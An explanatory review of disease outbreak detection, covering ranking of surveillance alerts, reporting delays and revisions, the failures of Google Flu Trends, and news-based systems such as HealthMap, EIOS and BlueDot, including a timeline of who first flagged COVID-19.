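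The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) also had too many alerts. Its software for monitoring emergency-room visits raised about 35,000 statistical alerts a week, and health workers often ignored them all, according to *What Can You Really Do with 35,000 Statistical Alerts a Week Anyways?* (Coletta and Zhou, 2019). The two CDC researchers ranked the alerts by features such as the size of the count and the number of recent alerts for the same county, then reviewed the top 20. They found several real clusters this way, including health workers exposed to meningitis bacteria and children exposed to a bat at a summer camp. In their short report, they do not state how many of the 20 were real or what the other alerts contained. The top 5% of alerts averaged 27 visits and the rest averaged 5, so the ranking favoured places with many patients.

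### Ranking by how unusual a value is

Delphi's ranking software first predicts each value from the days around it, giving the closest days the most weight. It then scores the reported value by how far it lies above or below the prediction, relative to the usual error in that stream. These raw scores aren't comparable between streams, because the prediction method fits some streams poorly and consistently gives them high scores.

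To make the scores comparable, the software sorts the country's regions into about 370 groups of neighbours. It pools each group's highest raw score from each of up to 28 surrounding days, for a total of up to about 10,000 values. A data point's final score depends on its position in that pool, so it reaches the top of the list only if it is extreme compared with other regions' recent extremes. In the summer of 2023, this method reduced the daily ties for first place from about 14,000 to 21.

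The developers call the system AI, but the version they described in 2024 contains no neural network or language model. They tested two deep-learning detectors, but these matched experts' judgments less well and would have needed about four times Delphi's computing power.

With a ranked list, a reviewer opens the top entry and compares its graph with those of nearby counties, the state and the nation. The reviewer records the type and severity of the event, then decides whether to go on to the next entry. In 2023 reviewers usually checked the top 20 to 25 entries. The cut-off now depends on how much time the reviewer has. If 60 real events occurred on one day, a reviewer who stopped after 25 entries would miss at least 35 of them, even with a perfect ranking.

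Delphi's 2024 ranking formula multiplies each raw score by the logarithm of the population, because the experts gave priority to larger places. Health officials had told Delphi they feared that an automated system would overlook less populous areas. Under this formula, a county of 10,000 people needs a raw score 1.5 times as high as that of a county of a million to rank equally. The developers also found that the scores did not match expert judgment for trends longer than a week. This is a serious limitation for outbreak detection, because a slow outbreak raises the values on neighbouring days as well as on the day under review, so that day's value stays close to the prediction.

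### The three-month deployment study

Joshi, Gormley and colleagues tested the system in daily use for three months, after registering their plan. They began with the ranked list in a new interface. They then added filters for place and data source, then a map and panels that showed where high scores were concentrated, and finally a display of how scores had changed as the data changed. Each phase lasted three to four weeks. Reviewers had no quota and could stop whenever they liked.

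The reviewers recorded up to 49 events in a session, compared with one or two before, and 54 times as many events per minute. This comparison was with manual browsing, although the abstract presents the result as a gain over "traditional alert-based methods". An earlier version of the paper, *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025), explains that reviewers had given up on the alerts and spent 120 weeks using intuition to choose which data to inspect, for example after hearing something in the news.

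The new system was also five times as fast as a bare prototype that already used the ranking. Dividing 54 by 5 suggests that the ranking made reviewers about 11 times as fast as manual browsing, and that the better interface accounted for the rest. This is close to the ninefold gain from the ranking reported in the 2024 study. That study also came closest to testing the ranking against alerts. For one week, experts checked 10 random points from the thousands that tied under the older method, then the top 10 from the new ranking. They found four times as many points worth investigating in the new ranking. This fourfold gain is more relevant than the 54-fold one to an agency deciding whether to replace its alerts, though it comes from a single week.

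The deployment study had no reference record of outbreaks, so it could not measure whether Delphi caught them earlier or missed fewer of them. It also did not examine whether any health department acted sooner, and its count of events mixes outbreaks with data faults. The study did find some evidence of quality. Reviewers corrected none of their records, compared with at least three corrections during the prototype's trial. They also linked separate records into larger patterns, such as repeated spikes of respiratory illness in several Puerto Rican counties, and a later check found that these patterns corresponded to notable public health events. But the reviewers had helped design the system, and at least one was an author of the paper. No parallel group used the old method, so practice may explain part of the gain.

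Researchers can measure recall and delay with this kind of data. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Combining digital data streams and epidemic networks for real time outbreak detection*, tested a different detector on 488 rises in COVID-19 between January 2021 and June 2022. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it found 80% to 95% of the rises with the best data streams, less than two weeks after they began. It found 30% to 50% with middling streams such as doctor visits, and usually below 20% with the weakest. The best results are probably too high, since the researchers had used the same three streams to define the rises. COVID-19 waves are also far larger than the local clusters that city health departments look for.

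### False alarms and misses under human review

When public health experts asked the Delphi team how to interpret false positives and false negatives, the team distinguished the software's errors from the reviewers'. The software produces a false positive when it ranks an ordinary value highly or points to the wrong value. In about 14% of the events that reviewers evaluated, the real source was a data point near the one the software had picked. A reviewer could find the right data point from the graph, but a fully automatic system would have reported the wrong date or place.

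A false positive occurs when a reviewer records something as an event that isn't one. Joshi, Gormley and colleagues think this is rare, because recording an event takes thought and nobody had to correct a record. The lack of corrections is weak evidence, since unnoticed errors also go uncorrected.

The Delphi team considers misses much more common. Reviewers occasionally dismiss a real event, but most misses are probably in data that nobody opens. Reviewers may also trust the ranking too much and stop after several uninteresting entries, even if something important lies further down. The team acknowledges that public health experts care more about speed and recall than about precision, but the study mainly measured how productively reviewers spent their time, which is closer to precision. Checking a random sample of unopened data would reveal little, because real events are rare among millions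 of points. Inserting artificial outbreaks, as researchers did in New York and Seattle, would give a better estimate of what reviewers miss.

### Reporting changes that look like outbreaks

In March 2022 Nevada's reported COVID-19 cases rose sharply while actual cases were falling. A data fault caused the spike, and another followed in July. Several forecasting models used the faulty figures and predicted similar spikes, and their teams sent these forecasts to the CDC. Joshi, Gormley and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing FlaSH, Part 1*, note that such an error is hard for a forecasting team to catch because the team has 600 forecasts to check every week, covering 50 states, three measures and four weeks ahead. A reviewer of the original data could instead compare Nevada's figures with those of neighbouring states and its own counties.

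A new rule about which hospital admissions to record can also make the count rise, and a reviewer who knows about the rule can dismiss the rise at once. Some revisions lower the count later. In New Zealand, the health agency added some COVID-19 admissions late and removed others after deciding that COVID-19 was not the reason for the stay, according to *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026).

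### Late reports that hide a rise

More often, the latest count is too low because reports are still arriving. Suppose a city receives 80% of its case reports by the end of each week and the remaining 20% during the following week. These figures are invented:

| | Actual cases | First count, at the end of that week | Count on display at the end of week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 200 | 160 | 200 |
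| Week 2 | 200 | 160 | 200 |
| Week 3 | 250 | 200 | 200 |

Cases rose by 25% in week 3, but the display shows three equal weeks, so a rule that compares the latest count with earlier ones will not raise an alert. The first counts rose from 160 to 200, but this is visible only if someone saved them before late reports replaced them.

The city could instead divide its latest count by 0.8, which gives the correct 250. This works only if 80% of reports arrive on time. If a holiday cuts that share to 64%, the first count will be 160 and the corrected figure will be 200, which hides the rise again. If the laboratories speed up and report everything on time, an ordinary week of 200 cases will become 250 after correction and look like an outbreak.

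Reporting delays vary widely. *Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams* (Tang, Rumack and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 90% of confirmed COVID-19 cases in Massachusetts reached the state's data within seven days, while counts based on insurance claims took more than 180 days to settle in most states. Percentages can be revised up or down because positive results and total visits may arrive at different speeds. The first figure for the share of claims that involved COVID-19 differed from the figure 60 days later by about 57% on average. The Delphi team's model, trained on past revisions, cut this error to about 15%. It did worse during the Omicron wave, when a surge in infections strained reporting systems and changed the pattern of delays. A large new outbreak is likely to cause the same problem, so the model's corrections may be least reliable when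 health agencies most need them.

Data revisions can also make a forecasting system look better than it is. A Google system that uses language models to write forecasting software appeared to beat the CDC's combined forecast of COVID-19 hospital admissions by 11% in the 2024/25 season. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, showed that Google's system had used the final, corrected figures, while the CDC forecast had used those available at the time. The two were equally accurate when the latest figure was later revised by 1% or less, but Google's system was 31% better when the revision exceeded 25%, which happened in 18% of cases. The test therefore could not show that Google's system was the better forecaster. A revised version competed in real time in 2025/26 and came first for all three diseases in the contest.

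### The 2025 shutdown

When the US federal government shut down on October 1, 2025, updates to much of the national health data stopped. PopHIVE, a service that tracks these figures, reported on October 31 in *What's the latest in respiratory virus trends?* (2025) that the CDC had last updated its data on hospital admissions, emergency visits and positive tests on September 26. The next national influenza update came on November 14, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *ED flu visits rise in children*.

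States had to rely on their own data, which were sometimes incomplete. Georgia paused its influenza report, according to Kiowa County Press' *Shutdown leaves gaps in states’ health data, possibly endangering lives*. The state could still track emergency-room visits, but some of its hospitals reported cases directly to the CDC, so it could not simply add up the missing numbers itself.

Influenza activity was still low when the data returned, so the gap did not hide a national influenza wave. A similar gap in January could have hidden the season's peak. Tang and colleagues note that a missing update usually looks the same in the data as an update with no changes, so software can mistake an interrupted feed for a calm week. Once reporting resumes, the gap may disappear from the record. CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2025) now has an edition for the week ending October 4. A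 developer who tests a model on that archive without checking publication dates will give it figures that health departments did not have until November.

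## Google Flu Trends: estimating influenza from web searches

Google Flu Trends was a public website that estimated current influenza activity from Google searches between November 2008 and August 2015. The CDC publishes the share of doctor visits that involve influenza-like illness (a fever with a cough or sore throat), but its figures came out one to two weeks late. Google could produce an estimate within about a day. The system used ordinary regression and an automated choice of search terms, not a neural network or a language model. It only counted searches, unlike systems that look for reports of outbreaks in news and social media.

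Even a perfect estimate of how many people had flu-like symptoms would not have measured influenza itself. *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States* cites studies in which 20% to 70% of tested patients with these symptoms had influenza.

### How the model chose its search terms

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues described the method in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (2009). They started with the 50 million most common searches in the United States and calculated each one's weekly share of all searches in each of nine regions. They tested every search separately against 128 weeks of CDC figures per region, fitting 450 million small models, and ranked the searches by how well they predicted weeks left out of the fitting. They then combined the top searches in groups of different sizes and found that a group of 45 gave the best fit.

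The final model had a single input:

logit(I(t)) = α · logit(Q(t)) + ε

I(t) is the share of doctor visits in week t that involve influenza-like illness, Q(t) is the share of searches that match one of the 45 terms, α is a number fitted to past data, and ε is the error. The logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of its odds.

Suppose α is 1 (an invented value) and the current estimate is 3% of visits. If the share of matching searches doubles, the odds double from 0.031 to 0.062 and the estimate rises to 5.8%. The estimate rises by the same amount whether searches doubled because twice as many people are ill or because healthy people are searching after a news story.

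The estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures on 42 weeks of new data from 2007 and 2008. Ginsberg and colleagues warned that a recall of a popular cold remedy could cause a false alert, and that searches by anxious healthy people might inflate the estimates in a pandemic.

The ranked list of search terms also contained a warning sign. The top 45 terms were all related to influenza, but 19 of the next 55 were not, including searches about high school basketball, whose season coincides with flu season. Accuracy fell sharply when the 81st term, "oscar nominations", was added. The unrelated terms were left out only because they ranked below the cut-off that gave the best fit, not because anyone had removed them by hand.

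Some of the 50 million candidate searches will match influenza by coincidence, and the 128 weeks of data covered only four winters. Any search that rises every winter can fit those four well and will probably fit a fifth, so the test on 2007/08 could not rule out coincidental matches. The CDC also published no figures outside the influenza season, so the model was fitted without any summer weeks.

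### The missed wave of 2009

A new H1N1 influenza virus reached the United States in spring 2009. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) measured how far illness rose above its usual seasonal level during that first wave. Google's national estimates showed only 3% of the excess illness recorded in the CDC's data. In New York City, influenza-like illness reached 14.3% of emergency-room visits, while Google's estimate for New York State peaked at 1.4%. The city's emergency-room data were available as quickly as Google's estimates.

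Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), from Google and the CDC, investigated the failure in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*. They found that 48% of the searches counted by the original model concerned complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia, or their symptoms, and only 2% contained the word "flu". During the pandemic, searches for the symptoms of bronchitis and pneumonia fell well below the level expected from the CDC's figures, while searches for "symptoms of flu" continued to track those figures closely.

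In September 2009 Google replaced the model with one that used about 160 search terms, 72% of which contained "flu". Its estimates for the first wave correlated at 0.95 with the CDC's data, compared with 0.29 for the original model. But Google had trained the new model on that wave, so the higher correlation doesn't show whether the model would have detected it. The autumn wave was a real test, and Olson and colleagues found that the model captured 74% of the national excess.

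### The overestimates of 2011 to 2013

The new model later overestimated flu instead. From August 2011 to the start of September 2013, its national estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. At the peak of the 2012/13 season, it estimated that influenza-like illness accounted for 10.6% of doctor visits, compared with 6.1% in the CDC's data. Olson and colleagues calculated that its estimate of excess illness for the whole season was 2.7 times too high nationally and 3.0 times too high in New York City.

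The timing was wrong as well. Google's national estimates crossed the epidemic threshold eight weeks before the CDC's figures did and peaked three weeks after them. Its estimates for New York City crossed the threshold 11 weeks early.

### How well the proposed causes explain the errors

The choice of search terms explains much of the 2009 failure. Cook and colleagues used Google's search records to show which terms stopped working. These were searches whose link with influenza had held only in ordinary winters, rather than absurd matches like basketball. It is less clear why the link broke. People may search differently when they fall ill in warm weather, and mildly ill people went to the doctor more readily in the first weeks of the pandemic, which raised the CDC's figures.

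Chance matches are less likely to explain the later overestimates, because the 2009 model used search terms more directly related to influenza. Outsiders could not check this because Google had not published the full list of terms. *The new thing in google flu trends is traditional data* (2014) reports that David Lazer, a political scientist who had criticised the service, was still asking to see at least some of them.

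Changes to Google's search engine are a second possible cause of the overestimates. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms. Both changes could have increased searches without more illness. Their timing roughly fits the long run of overestimates, and critics found that searches for influenza treatments rose and fell with the errors. This evidence is circumstantial, and cold and flu remedies made up only about 4% of the searches in the 2009 model, so extra remedy searches are unlikely to have doubled the estimates on their own. Google could have compared users who saw the suggestions with users who didn't, but its published accounts include no such test.

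The third possible explanation is news coverage. Olson and colleagues suggest that it may have changed how people searched in 2012/13, but they did not measure this. It also can't easily explain two years of overestimates, which included a mild season. However, the retraining may have made the model more sensitive to news, since the share of its searches that contained "flu" rose from 2% to 38%. *Learning from pandemics* (Mesquita, Loureiro and colleagues, 2026), a study of other search data, provides better evidence that news can distort such models. It found that adding the terms most closely linked to media coverage made estimates of influenza and COVID-19 cases worse.

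The cause of the overestimates therefore remains uncertain, and all three factors may have contributed.

### Correcting the estimates with official data

Google could reduce the error without knowing its cause. Stefansen (2014), a Google engineer, wrote in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine* that the company had retrained the model only once a year and had used no CDC data during the season. When the CDC's figures showed within a week or two that an estimate had been too high, Google did not use them to correct the next one.

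Kandula and Shaman (2019) tested a correction in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*. For each week, they used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to produce a corrected estimate from Google's four latest estimates and the CDC's last three figures. They trained it on data from earlier weeks. The table gives the average squared error, in squared percentage points, so large misses count heavily. The four ordinary seasons are 2010/11, 2011/12, 2013/14 and 2014/15.

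| Estimate | Four ordinary seasons | 2012/13 |
|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends as published | 0.38 | 5.75 |
| Forecast from earlier CDC data alone | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Google Flu Trends corrected with CDC data | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| CDC's first figure, about a week later | about 0.14 | 0.18 |

The correction cut Google's error by 44% in ordinary seasons and by 89% in 2012/13 (the paper's abstract gives 80%). In ordinary seasons, the corrected estimates were also more accurate than a forecast from CDC data alone, so the searches added information. In 2012/13, including the searches made the estimate less accurate than using CDC data alone, though by much less than Google's published figures suggest.

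Kandula and Shaman also argue that earlier critics were unfair to compare Google's estimates with the CDC's final figures, because officials must act on provisional ones. They conclude that the corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's first figures. Their season-by-season results don't support this, because the CDC's first figure had the smaller error in four of the five seasons. The search data were useful because they gave an estimate a week earlier. Including the corrected estimate cut the average error of forecasts one to four weeks ahead by about 20%.

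Other researchers reached similar results. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* reports that adding Google's estimates to past influenza levels reduced error by 16% to 53%, depending on how many past weeks the model was trained on. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (2015) describes a model that combines individual search terms with recent CDC figures and the usual seasonal pattern. The model improved significantly on the latest version of Google Flu Trends. It is trained only on the latest two years of data, so it can drop a search term when people's habits change.

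Google adopted the same idea in its last model, which took in CDC data during the 2014/15 season. Kandula and Shaman found no marked improvement over the previous versions.

### Why a good match can make a poor alarm

In 2012/13 Google's national estimates explained 90% of the week-to-week variation in the CDC's figures, even though they were far too high. This is possible because correlation measures only whether two series rise and fall together, so estimates that were exactly double the truth every week would correlate perfectly. But an outbreak alarm depends on the level, because it goes off when the estimate crosses a threshold. Estimates that run too high set it off weeks early, and estimates that run too low, as in spring 2009, may never set it off.

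The correlation also depends on which weeks are included. For the first pandemic wave, Olson and colleagues' national figures imply a correlation of about 0.95 for the original model, but Cook and colleagues reported 0.29. Cook and colleagues started their period four weeks earlier and left out the two weeks with the most intense news coverage.

Google Flu Trends published estimates of flu activity but no outbreak alerts, so users had to decide what counted as an outbreak. *FluBreaks* (Pervaiz et al., 2012) tested 24 versions of eight alarm rules on Google's estimates for three regions from 2003 to 2011. It compared the resulting alerts with outbreaks that two epidemiologists had marked in the CDC's data. An alert counted as early if it came in the two weeks before the outbreak began.

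| Type of rule | Outbreaks caught | Outbreak-free weeks with an alert | Early alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative binomial (allows for highly variable counts) | 99% | 28% | 76% |
| Poisson (assumes less variation) | 99% | 18% | 55% |
| Normal (includes C1, C2 and C3) | 96% | 11% | 37% |
| Comparison with past years | 64% | 3% | 22% |

These figures come from the paper's detailed results because its abstract swaps the figures for the first two groups. If 35 weeks of the year are free of outbreaks, a rule that flags 28% of them produces about ten weeks of false alarms. The rules based on comparisons with past years would produce about one week, but they missed more than a third of the outbreaks and rarely gave early warning.

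Performance in real use would probably have been worse. Most of the outbreaks were winter epidemics that health agencies expect anyway. In 2009, Google also replaced its historical estimates with those of the retrained model, so the data for the first pandemic wave almost certainly came from a model fitted to that wave. An alarm rule running in real time would have had only the original estimates, which hardly rose during that wave.

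### Search data after 2015

On August 20, 2015, Google announced in *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* that it was ending the public site. It kept the old estimates available and offered search data to the CDC, Columbia University and Boston Children's Hospital for their own models. The company told MobiHealthNews that the closure did not reflect a lack of confidence in the data (*Google Flu Trends website shuts down*).

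Researchers now often use searches alongside official figures. *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (2025) adds cleaned-up search data to forecasts of influenza hospital admissions one week ahead, because official data arrive a week late. *Dengue nowcasting in Brazil by combining official surveillance data and Google Trends* (2025) applies the approach to dengue, but Brazil's surveillance systems have not widely adopted the method. *Compressing Search with Language Models* (2024) uses a language model to convert searches into numerical summaries of their meaning, so related searches can contribute even if no single term is reliable. Its estimates of influenza rates matched or beat those of more complex combined models.

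Searches may be better at showing the direction of an epidemic than its size. *Evaluating Google Trends as a proxy for symptom incidence* (2025) found that searches in England in the winter of 2023/24 matched the timing and growth of symptoms reported in a community survey. Such a survey avoids one weakness of the CDC's figures, which depend on who goes to the doctor. But the search and survey data were on different scales, and the comparison covered only national trends, so it doesn't show whether searches would reveal an outbreak in one city.

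The accuracy of estimates still depends on which search terms are used. Mesquita and colleagues grouped 42 influenza-related searches by how they rose and fell during the 2009 pandemic, then used each group to estimate cases in later seasons. One group of nine terms gave better estimates than the full set in four of six test periods, equally good estimates in one and worse estimates in one. These influenza models used no recent case counts, so the study does not show how much the nine terms would add to official data.

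The gains were smaller for COVID-19, even with recent case counts included. Searches about loss of smell became less useful after early 2022, when Omicron had become the dominant variant and testing habits were changing. Mesquita and colleagues therefore recommend continually checking whether each search term is still useful. They also warn that Google can change the price, limits or availability of its data, which would interrupt any health agency system that relies on it.

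## HealthMap, EIOS and their successors: finding outbreaks in news and social media

*Event-based surveillance* means searching news, official statements, social media and other informal reports for signs of outbreaks. It aims to catch unusual events, such as a cluster of unexplained pneumonia, before laboratories and health ministries confirm them. A rise in web searches can suggest that more people feel ill, but a news story can name the town, disease and number of cases.

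### From a news story to an alert

The software first collects text from news sites, official websites, forums and social media. It can't collect what nobody publishes, so it may miss an outbreak if the district has no local reporters or the government suppresses the story. It then discards articles in languages it can't process, however clear they are.

Next, a classifier labels each article with a disease and a place. It can easily misread numbers. Nita Madhav, who ran the disease-monitoring firm Metabiota, explains in the Associated Press article *Can AI flag disease outbreaks faster than humans* that health agencies sometimes report new cases and sometimes running totals, which the software can mix up. If a city's running total goes from 50 on Monday to 55 on Tuesday, it has five new cases, but software that mistakes the total for new cases would record 55.

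One outbreak can generate hundreds of near-identical stories, so the system also has to remove duplicates. Ganser, Thiébaut and Buckeridge (2022), in *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection*, discarded 9,012 (28%) of 31,796 influenza reports from one system as duplicates. Removing duplicates keeps analysts from being overwhelmed by repeated stories, but a filter that removes too many reports can hide a second outbreak that resembles the first.

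Finally, an analyst decides whether a report is credible and serious enough to investigate. The analyst may misjudge the report or never get to it. Fortune (2020) found that all the AI alert systems it covered still relied on people for this step.

### HealthMap, EIOS, BlueDot and EPIWATCH

The table lists four systems that come up often in discussions of AI and outbreaks. Ganser and colleagues describe the first two. The BlueDot figures come from The National's *Coronavirus*, and the EPIWATCH description comes from *Using Open-Source Intelligence to Detect Early Signals of COVID-19 in China*, by Kpozehouen, Chen and colleagues.

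| System | Run by | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| HealthMap | Boston Children's Hospital | News, expert reports and official alerts |
| EIOS (Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources) | World Health Organization (WHO) and partners, since 2017 | Output of several systems, including HealthMap |
| BlueDot | A company in Toronto | About 100,000 websites in 65 languages, every 15 minutes |
| EPIWATCH | University of New South Wales, since 2016 | News, social media and government reports |

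HealthMap publishes its results openly, while BlueDot serves paying clients and adds airline data to estimate where a disease may travel. EPIWATCH's epidemiologists correct the labels its software assigns, and the software learns from the corrections. All four systems predate modern language models, although their owners have kept changing them.

Many of these systems also take in reports from ProMED, a volunteer-led service founded in the 1990s. Its experts read tips from colleagues and the press, check them, and publish short reports with comments.

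### Seasonal influenza in 24 countries

Ganser and colleagues tested HealthMap and EIOS on seasonal influenza. They counted each system's weekly influenza reports for each country, from 2013 to 2019 for HealthMap and from late 2017 to 2019 for EIOS. They then used a statistical method to find points where the average number of reports shifted, and treated a sustained rise as a detected outbreak. They applied the same method to laboratory-confirmed cases to create the reference record of outbreaks.

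The systems detected 175 of 238 outbreaks (74%) at some point, but only 22 (9%) within two weeks before or after the onset. HealthMap had no timely detections in 12 of the 24 countries, and EIOS had none in 19. In 15 countries, more than half of the typical outbreak had passed by the time EIOS detected it. (The 238 appears to be the sum of the tests of both systems, so some outbreaks probably count twice.)

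The timely share is close to what chance would produce. A window of two weeks on either side of the onset covers about 8% to 10% of the year, so a system that marked one outbreak a year at a random date would count as timely about that often. In some countries, though, the reports clearly followed the influenza season. HealthMap detected every outbreak in the United States, on average with 94% of the outbreak still to come. Only two of the seven detections counted as timely, which suggests that some alerts came more than two weeks before the official onset, too early to count.

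The main objection is that the study counted articles without reading them. An analyst might act on a single article about three unexplained deaths, but it would barely change a weekly count. Seasonal influenza is also a poor test for systems designed to find unusual events, because newspapers have little reason to cover the start of an ordinary winter epidemic. Ganser and colleagues accept this and expect their results to understate how well the systems detect rarer diseases. They cite earlier studies in which informal reports revealed Ebola and dengue outbreaks before official bodies did.

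In one respect, though, the test favored the statistical method, which used the whole series of counts, including the weeks after each rise that a live system would not have. The study is therefore good evidence against using the number of articles as an alarm, but it can't show how often a skilled reader of the same articles would notice an outbreak.

### Places with little health news

HealthMap worked best where it had many reports to draw on. It detected a larger share of outbreaks in countries with a higher human development index, a United Nations measure of income, education and life expectancy. It also tended to detect outbreaks earlier in countries with more reports. HealthMap detected 55% of outbreaks in India, which has no clear influenza season, and all of those in the United States.

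Missing languages seem unlikely to explain all such gaps. Ganser and colleagues say that HealthMap collected few reports from 12 countries whose official languages it did not cover. But their list includes Nigeria, where the official language is English, and Uruguay, Ecuador and Costa Rica, which speak Spanish, as does Argentina, where reports were frequent. For those four at least, a shortage of online health news seems a likelier cause. The statistical analysis also showed no effect of language coverage, although 24 countries are too few to rule one out.

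Newer language models can read many more languages than older filters could, so the language gap should shrink, but they can't detect outbreaks that nobody wrote about. Gaps in news coverage also affect flood systems that use news reports as a record of past floods.

### Bird flu in March 2010

H5N1 avian influenza is a better test, since a human case is news almost anywhere. Barboza, Vaillant and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of Epidemic Intelligence Systems Integrated in the Early Alerting and Reporting*, studied 29 events from March 2010 (14 human cases and 15 animal outbreaks). They used official reports by the WHO and the World Organisation for Animal Health as the reference. They counted a detection if a system reported the event before the official body did.

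The researchers first imitated an analyst's daily work by reviewing everything that six systems had flagged as possible H5N1 in March. Each system alone included 9 to 11 of the 29 events (31% to 38%), and together they included 21 (72%). The researchers then searched seven systems for each known event, without limiting the search to March. This time, individual systems included 38% to 72% of the events, and all seven together included 93%.

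| | Best single system | All systems combined |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the month's reports | 38% | 72% |
| Searching later for known events | 72% | 93% |

Part of the difference between the two rows comes from reports published before March, which only the later search could count. The rest is probably reports that were in the systems but that an analyst would not have found among everything else. Claims about what a system "detected" often rest on this later kind of search, which is much easier because the researcher already knows what to look for.

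Combining the systems also produced more to read. The six systems flagged 788 items, of which only 21 were the first report of a real event, a precision of 3%. This understates their precision, because 41 correct reports were counted as errors when another system had reported the same event. Counting those as correct would raise precision to about 8%, and removing duplicates well would raise it further by shortening the list.

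Human editors may have helped too. ProMED, which uses them, had 9 hits among 37 items, while the fully automated MedISys, a European Commission system, had 11 among 347. Barboza and colleagues advise against ranking the systems on these numbers because the systems differed in design and required different methods of data collection. The sample was also small, covering one disease over one month.

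In the later search, the combined systems were on average 10 days ahead of the official reports. An official report can appear only after a national government notifies the international body, which can take time. Local doctors or veterinarians may have known of the event throughout those 10 days.

### When to start and stop the clock

Measuring timeliness requires a starting point and an end point, and the studies above show that the result depends heavily on which ones are chosen. A fixed window around the onset can exclude a useful early alert. Comparing alerts with official reports makes a system look faster when the government is slow to report.

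In *Early Detection Intervals for Evaluating Event-Based Surveillance System* (2026), Shen, AbdelMalik and colleagues proposed a fairer way to measure how early an alert comes. Their "early detection interval" starts when a pathogen first enters a country and ends when ordinary case counts first rise. An alert before the interval is probably about something else, while one after it adds little. If the interval lasts 28 days and an alert comes on day 10, the system took 10 days to detect the pathogen and was 18 days ahead of the case counts.

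The team calculated these intervals for the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus in 117 countries. Each interval started at the earliest genetic evidence of Omicron, either the date of the first sample or an estimate from the virus's family tree. It ended at the earliest rise in weekly case counts found by any of three detection methods, including the C2 rule. The median interval was 28 days, and half of the countries had intervals between 18 and 44 days.

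These figures suggest that there was often time for an earlier alert, but the paper did not test any alert system against them. Omicron is also an unusual test case because the median interval began on November 27, 2021, the day after the WHO named the variant. In about half of the countries, a news system would therefore have been searching for the arrival of a threat that was already widely known.

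The dataset includes 46 of 70 high-income countries but only 12 low-income ones, and the paper gives the total number of low-income countries as 41 in one place and 31 in another. The median interval in the low-income countries was just 16 days, but Shen and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean there was less to gain from early alerts there. Laboratories that sequence few samples find a variant late, so the interval starts later. A correct early alert could then fall before the interval and count as a mistake.

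### Who reported COVID-19 first

News stories in early 2020 credited AI with detecting COVID-19 before health officials did. The usual claim is that BlueDot was nine days ahead of the WHO, and *From fragmented to integrated surveillance in LMICs* (Francis and Reddy, 2026) still repeats it. The dates come from posts such as *BlueDot's Alerting System Sent One Of The Earliest Coronavirus Alerts* by the GDELT Project, a news-tracking service that supplies BlueDot with data. That post compares BlueDot's alert of December 31, 2019, with a WHO announcement on January 9.

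The timeline below combines that post with the WHO's log of its response (WHO, 2020), the Associated Press's reconstruction, and the Congressional Research Service's chronology for the US Congress, *COVID-19 and China*.

| Date | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 30 | Wuhan's health commission sends urgent notices about pneumonia cases to hospitals, and the notices leak online | Congressional Research Service |
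| December 30, about 7 p.m. in New York | A ProMED editor starts work on a report after a contact emails her a forum post about the notice | Associated Press |
| December 30, 11:12 p.m. in Boston | HealthMap issues an automated alert | Associated Press |
| About 30 minutes later | ProMED publishes a more detailed report | Associated Press |
| December 31 | The WHO's China office finds a public statement by Wuhan's health commission, and EIOS picks up the ProMED report | WHO |
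| December 31 | BlueDot issues its alert | GDELT Project |
| January 1 | The WHO asks China for information | WHO |
| January 3 | Chinese officials provide it | WHO |
| January 4 | The WHO announces the cluster on Twitter | WHO |
| January 9 | The WHO reports that the cause is a new coronavirus | WHO |

None of the systems found the outbreak before local officials did, because the first reports they picked up came from the officials' own notices. BlueDot detected the cluster on December 31, four days before the WHO's first public message. The claim of a nine-day lead counts to January 9, when the WHO reported the cause, which BlueDot had not identified on December 31. WHO staff also knew about the cluster by December 31, according to the organisation's own log. Its public messages of January 4 and 5 are easy to check.

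The order of the alerts also depends partly on time zones. HealthMap's alert went out late on December 30 in Boston, when it was already past noon on December 31 in Wuhan. Fortune reports that HealthMap was a day ahead of BlueDot, but with only a date for BlueDot's alert, the gap could be anything from under an hour to nearly 25 hours.

ProMED's editor started work four hours before HealthMap issued its alert and used the time to gather more detail. HealthMap rated its alert 3 out of 5 for seriousness, and its researchers took days to recognise how important it was. Speed was not the main difference between software and people, since foreign experts heard of the cluster within about a day of the leak either way. The WHO then took four more days to tell the public, two of them spent waiting for China's reply.

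BlueDot's airline data may have been more useful than its alert. In early January its founder and a Toronto physician used flight records to list the foreign cities most exposed to travellers from Wuhan. Thailand, Japan and Hong Kong received the most travellers. Thailand reported the first case outside China on January 13, and Japan reported a case on January 15.

Even a better system would have had almost no reports from which to detect the outbreak earlier in December. Kpozehouen and colleagues searched for early reports with EPIWATCH, Google and the Chinese search engine Baidu. They found 11 reports of pneumonia in China between October and December 2019, compared with 12 in the same months of 2018. The only apparent sign of an outbreak in Wuhan was a page dated December 26 about a suspected new coronavirus, and its link no longer worked. They suspect censorship, but local reporters may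 also not have heard of the cases, or may not have thought a few dozen cases of pneumonia in winter were news.

### One report, several alerts

On December 31, an analyst could have seen the Wuhan cluster on HealthMap, ProMED and EIOS, but the three sources were not independent. EIOS, the WHO's system, had found the ProMED report, which had begun with the leaked notice. HealthMap also takes in ProMED reports and helps run ProMED's website, and both feed EIOS. Specialists use the term *circular reporting* for one report that comes back through several channels and looks like independent evidence.

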